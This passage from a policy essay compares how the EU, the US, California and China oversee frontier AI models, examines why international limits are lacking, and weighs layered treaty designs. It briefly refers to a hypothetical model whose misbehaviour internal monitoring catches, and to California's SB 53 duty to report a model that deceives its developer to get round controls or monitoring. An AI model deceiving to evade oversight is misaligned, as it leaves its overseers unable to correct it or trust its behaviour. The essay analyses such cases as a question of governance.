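4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

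In the example, the monitoring team should catch the model's behaviour and the board should eventually hear about it, but no layer includes a report to the government or the public. The company also chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard points out that the accord sets no common testing method.

In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies, sharply criticises the accord's wording. By law, the agreements that CFIUS makes with companies to reduce security risks must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and the former official argues that no government lawyer would accept either word. This criticism is slightly too harsh, since the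 companies also write that they "are committed to doing this". They also acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

The accord has since become a little more concrete. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. Outsiders will be able to check whether the companies have hired six auditors, but probably not what the auditors found.

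The federal government can also examine models itself if the developer agrees. In an executive order of 2 June, Trump told agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order rules out using this framework as a basis for compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice-President Vance praised the preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

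California is stricter here than the federal government. Under SB 53, a developer must tell the state's emergency office within 15 days if a frontier model deceives it to get round its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count. The company in the example might therefore have to report. SB 53 is one of the few laws under which an alignment failure creates a legal duty. State officials can seek fines if a company fails to report, but they have no team of inspectors to detect unreported cases.

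China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI are binding, and Article 19 gives regulators a right to inspect. A provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, how people labelled the data and how its algorithms work, and must give officials technical help. Regulators can warn a provider that refuses and suspend its service. But the measures apply only to services offered to the public in China, not to models a company keeps for internal use. Under these rules, a Chinese counterpart of the company in the example could therefore finish its training run without telling anyone.

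The measures mainly concern what a service tells the public. A technical document issued in 2024 to guide the security assessments calls for at least 1,000 test questions, with acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The first type of unacceptable content it lists is anything that violates "core socialist values". China therefore already uses a pass mark for models, but it measures compliance with censorship rules rather than whether a model stops when told to.

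Chinese officials deal with loss of control mainly in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding, so companies can't currently be fined for ignoring it. The first version appeared in September 2024, and the latest is version 3.0. Version 2.0, from 2025, already covered loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The Carnegie Endowment calls the standards committee that released it China's most influential on AI, and considers the document a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the internet regulator keeps its influence by working through this committee. Ideas from the framework may therefore appear in binding rules later.

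| | EU | United States (federal) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may examine a model | Commission, or experts it appoints | An auditor the company hires; the government if the company agrees | Regulators |
| Before release | Yes, if the model is meant for the EU market | Voluntary access under the June order | Security assessment for services that could influence opinion |
| Models for internal use only | Doubtful | Company's own controls | Outside the 2023 measures |
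| If the company refuses | Fines; withdrawal from the market | No penalty in the accord | Warning; suspension of the service |

None of the three governments has officials permanently present during training. They also can't simply combine their findings, because the Commission's evaluators, an American company's auditor and a Chinese regulator would be answering different questions about the same model.

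### Five explanations for avoiding limits

Governments and researchers usually attribute the lack of international limits to sovereignty, rivalry, secrecy, immature measurement or slow procedure. Each explanation can be tested by checking what else it predicts.

Governments care about sovereignty, as the national security clause in the Council of Europe's convention shows, but they give some of it up when they expect enough in return. The 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, including the United States and China, let its inspectors visit private chemical plants, and the EU's 27 members let the Commission supervise AI models on their behalf. Sovereignty alone therefore does not explain the absence of international AI inspections.

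If **strategic rivalry** explains the lack of international limits, the United States and China should refuse limits that hold them back, and they do. Countries outside that race should find agreement easier, and to some extent they have. The six governments behind the Paris Call promised common evaluations, but they set no numerical limit, and neither has the OECD, where most members are allies. Rivals have also limited weapons when each feared the weapons more than falling behind, but Trump and Xi evidently don't see AI that way yet.

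There is good evidence of secrecy even within one country. In September 2026 a coalition asked Trump to publish the testing framework that agencies had written under his June order, because the process was confidential (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Since October the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has led the government's task force on AI (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). If officials won't show the American public how they test a model, they are unlikely to share those methods with Chinese inspectors.

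Secrecy explains the lack of inspections better than the lack of definitions. A government reveals nothing by agreeing that a "very large model" means one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspections can reveal secrets, but chemical inspections partly solve this by letting a plant cover equipment that has nothing to do with the inspection.

**Immature measurement** is a strong explanation for why alignment is left to national programmes. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives an example of legislators fixing a technical definition too early. In 1992 Congress wrote detailed rules for home recording, expecting digital tape machines to take over. Its definition of a digital music recording excluded anything on a computer's hard drive. MP3 players later copied music from hard drives, and a court held that the law didn't cover them, conceding that this would "effectively eviscerate the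 Act". A treaty that fixed today's alignment tests could fail in the same way.

The explanation is weaker for compute, because several jurisdictions already have laws that measure it. Governments also use imperfect measures when they care enough, as China does for political content. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a proposal from November, names a more basic obstacle, countries' disagreement about how serious the risks are. It suggests a common system for classifying risks, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's 1-to-7 scale for nuclear accidents.

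The International Nuclear Event Scale is a promising model because officials rate accidents after they happen and don't have to predict them. An AI version could distinguish an agent that strayed onto a test server from one that shut down a shipping port, long before anyone can measure alignment. The scale's weakness is that countries rate their own accidents. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 and raised it to level 7 a month later.

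Slow procedure seems at first to explain why work is left to national programmes. Apparently no one had ratified the Council of Europe's convention nearly two years after it opened for signature. Kerry and colleagues prefer a network to a central body partly because AI develops quickly. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), drawing on the history of other regimes, warned in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that a central body could be slow and brittle.

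But governments can agree on treaties quickly. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, they adopted a convention that requires states to notify each other of nuclear accidents, and it entered into force that October. Negotiators can also make a treaty easier to update. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without a new round of ratifications. Procedure slows governments that want a limit, but it doesn't explain a lack of support for one.

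Rivalry therefore explains most of the reluctance to limit models and compute, while immature methods of measurement explain most of the gap on alignment. American domestic policy may matter as much as either. The United States has no general law on frontier models, so it has little to offer in a negotiation, and it would be odd for it to accept an international duty that it refuses to impose at home.

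This could change. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Members of both parties already support two relevant bills:

- The American AI Security Act would oblige developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models, and information about their training, before release. The review would take 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and release would generally depend on following the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the company could go ahead.
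- The FRONTIER Act deals with transparency, outside audits and incident reports for developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations. It would originally have stopped states from adding duties of their own in these areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of its sponsors has now announced a version under which more protective state laws would survive.

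Trump could veto either bill, and the Democratic majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The first bill would also make secrecy a bigger problem abroad, because few other governments would trust a report from an American intelligence agency, though they might trust one from a civilian testing institute.

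### What the main camps want

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the American delegation was one of only two that voted against appointing the UN's Scientific Panel, which has no regulatory powers. This was a sharp change from March 2024, when the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI.

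The American position has some merit. If a national regulator chooses a bad test, other countries can learn from the mistake, whereas a world regulator would make it everywhere at once. Many UN members also censor their citizens, and Americans have good reason not to want those governments writing rules for chatbots. But the argument is harder to accept from the US government, which claims a say over who may rent chips in Malaysia and already exercises much of the central control over AI that exists today.

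China has taken the opposite line since October 2023, when it published its Global AI Governance Initiative and backed talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. It argues that every country should have an equal voice in rules that will affect it, which appeals to many governments that were left out of earlier initiatives. The position also demands little of Beijing, because no UN body can inspect a Chinese laboratory and China has not publicly offered to let one in. China has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization outside the UN. Geopolitechs expected that organisation to represent China and its allies abroad while China's internet regulator kept its own system at home.

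Middle powers such as Canada, Finland and Norway make the most direct case for outside oversight, because their citizens can be harmed by models that their officials have no right to examine. Their position is the clearest example of the first of the study's four factors. In the September statement, they asked for an institution that could enable verification, but they can't compel the two countries that matter most.

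They could still usefully recognise one another's rules. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) observes that no central body has the capacity or authority to coordinate national rules, and argues that countries that do this well could gain disproportionate influence. If Canada, Japan and the EU accepted the same test, a developer would need to pass it only once to satisfy all three, and would have a commercial reason to prefer that test to others.

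### Layered designs

Stauffacher tries to give each camp some of what it wants by dividing the subject into three layers:

1. **A narrow binding core.** States would accept legal duties only for loss of control and for the use of advanced AI to cause biological, cyber or military harm. The duties would apply to models trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also show abilities well beyond earlier ones.
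2. **Voluntary technical cooperation.** Governments and companies would share evaluation methods, formats for incident reports and standards for documenting models.
3. **National discretion.** Each state would decide everything else, including content, data, procurement and industrial policy.

He also proposes that poorer countries get help adapting open models, and access to shared regional computing power, in return for accepting the core. Otherwise, he argues, they would see it as an attempt by the leaders to stop them catching up. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty included a similar promise about peaceful nuclear technology, and he warns that many developing countries think the nuclear powers never properly kept it.

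Stauffacher's model is banking regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators agreed on stricter standards for banks whose collapse would endanger the whole system, and left most other banking rules to each country. Regulators identify these banks by size and other signs of importance, such as how many other banks depend on them, much as Stauffacher would combine compute with tested abilities.

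The comparison with banking is helpful, but it doesn't quite support a binding core, because the international standards for those banks are not a treaty. National regulators agree on the standards, then write them into their own law, and can delay or soften them. Banking is therefore a better precedent for the second layer, or for a core that countries adopt through domestic legislation.

Stauffacher's choice of institutions also conflicts with the exclusions described above. He wants states to negotiate the core in the UN Dialogue, but the core includes military harm, which is outside the Dialogue's mandate. He also wants the Scientific Panel to review the threshold on a fixed schedule, but the Panel has to remain "non-prescriptive". The General Assembly would have to change both mandates to allow this, and the United States would presumably object.

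The threshold could be the hardest part to get governments to accept. Stauffacher argues that rivals can negotiate over rules based on ability, because the same rules apply to American, Chinese and European models. In late 2026, however, no released Chinese model appeared to have reached even the lower compute figure, so the first companies covered would probably all be American. Negotiators could reduce the compute figure and rely more on the test of abilities, which would bring in the strongest Chinese models, but they would then need a test that both governments accepted.
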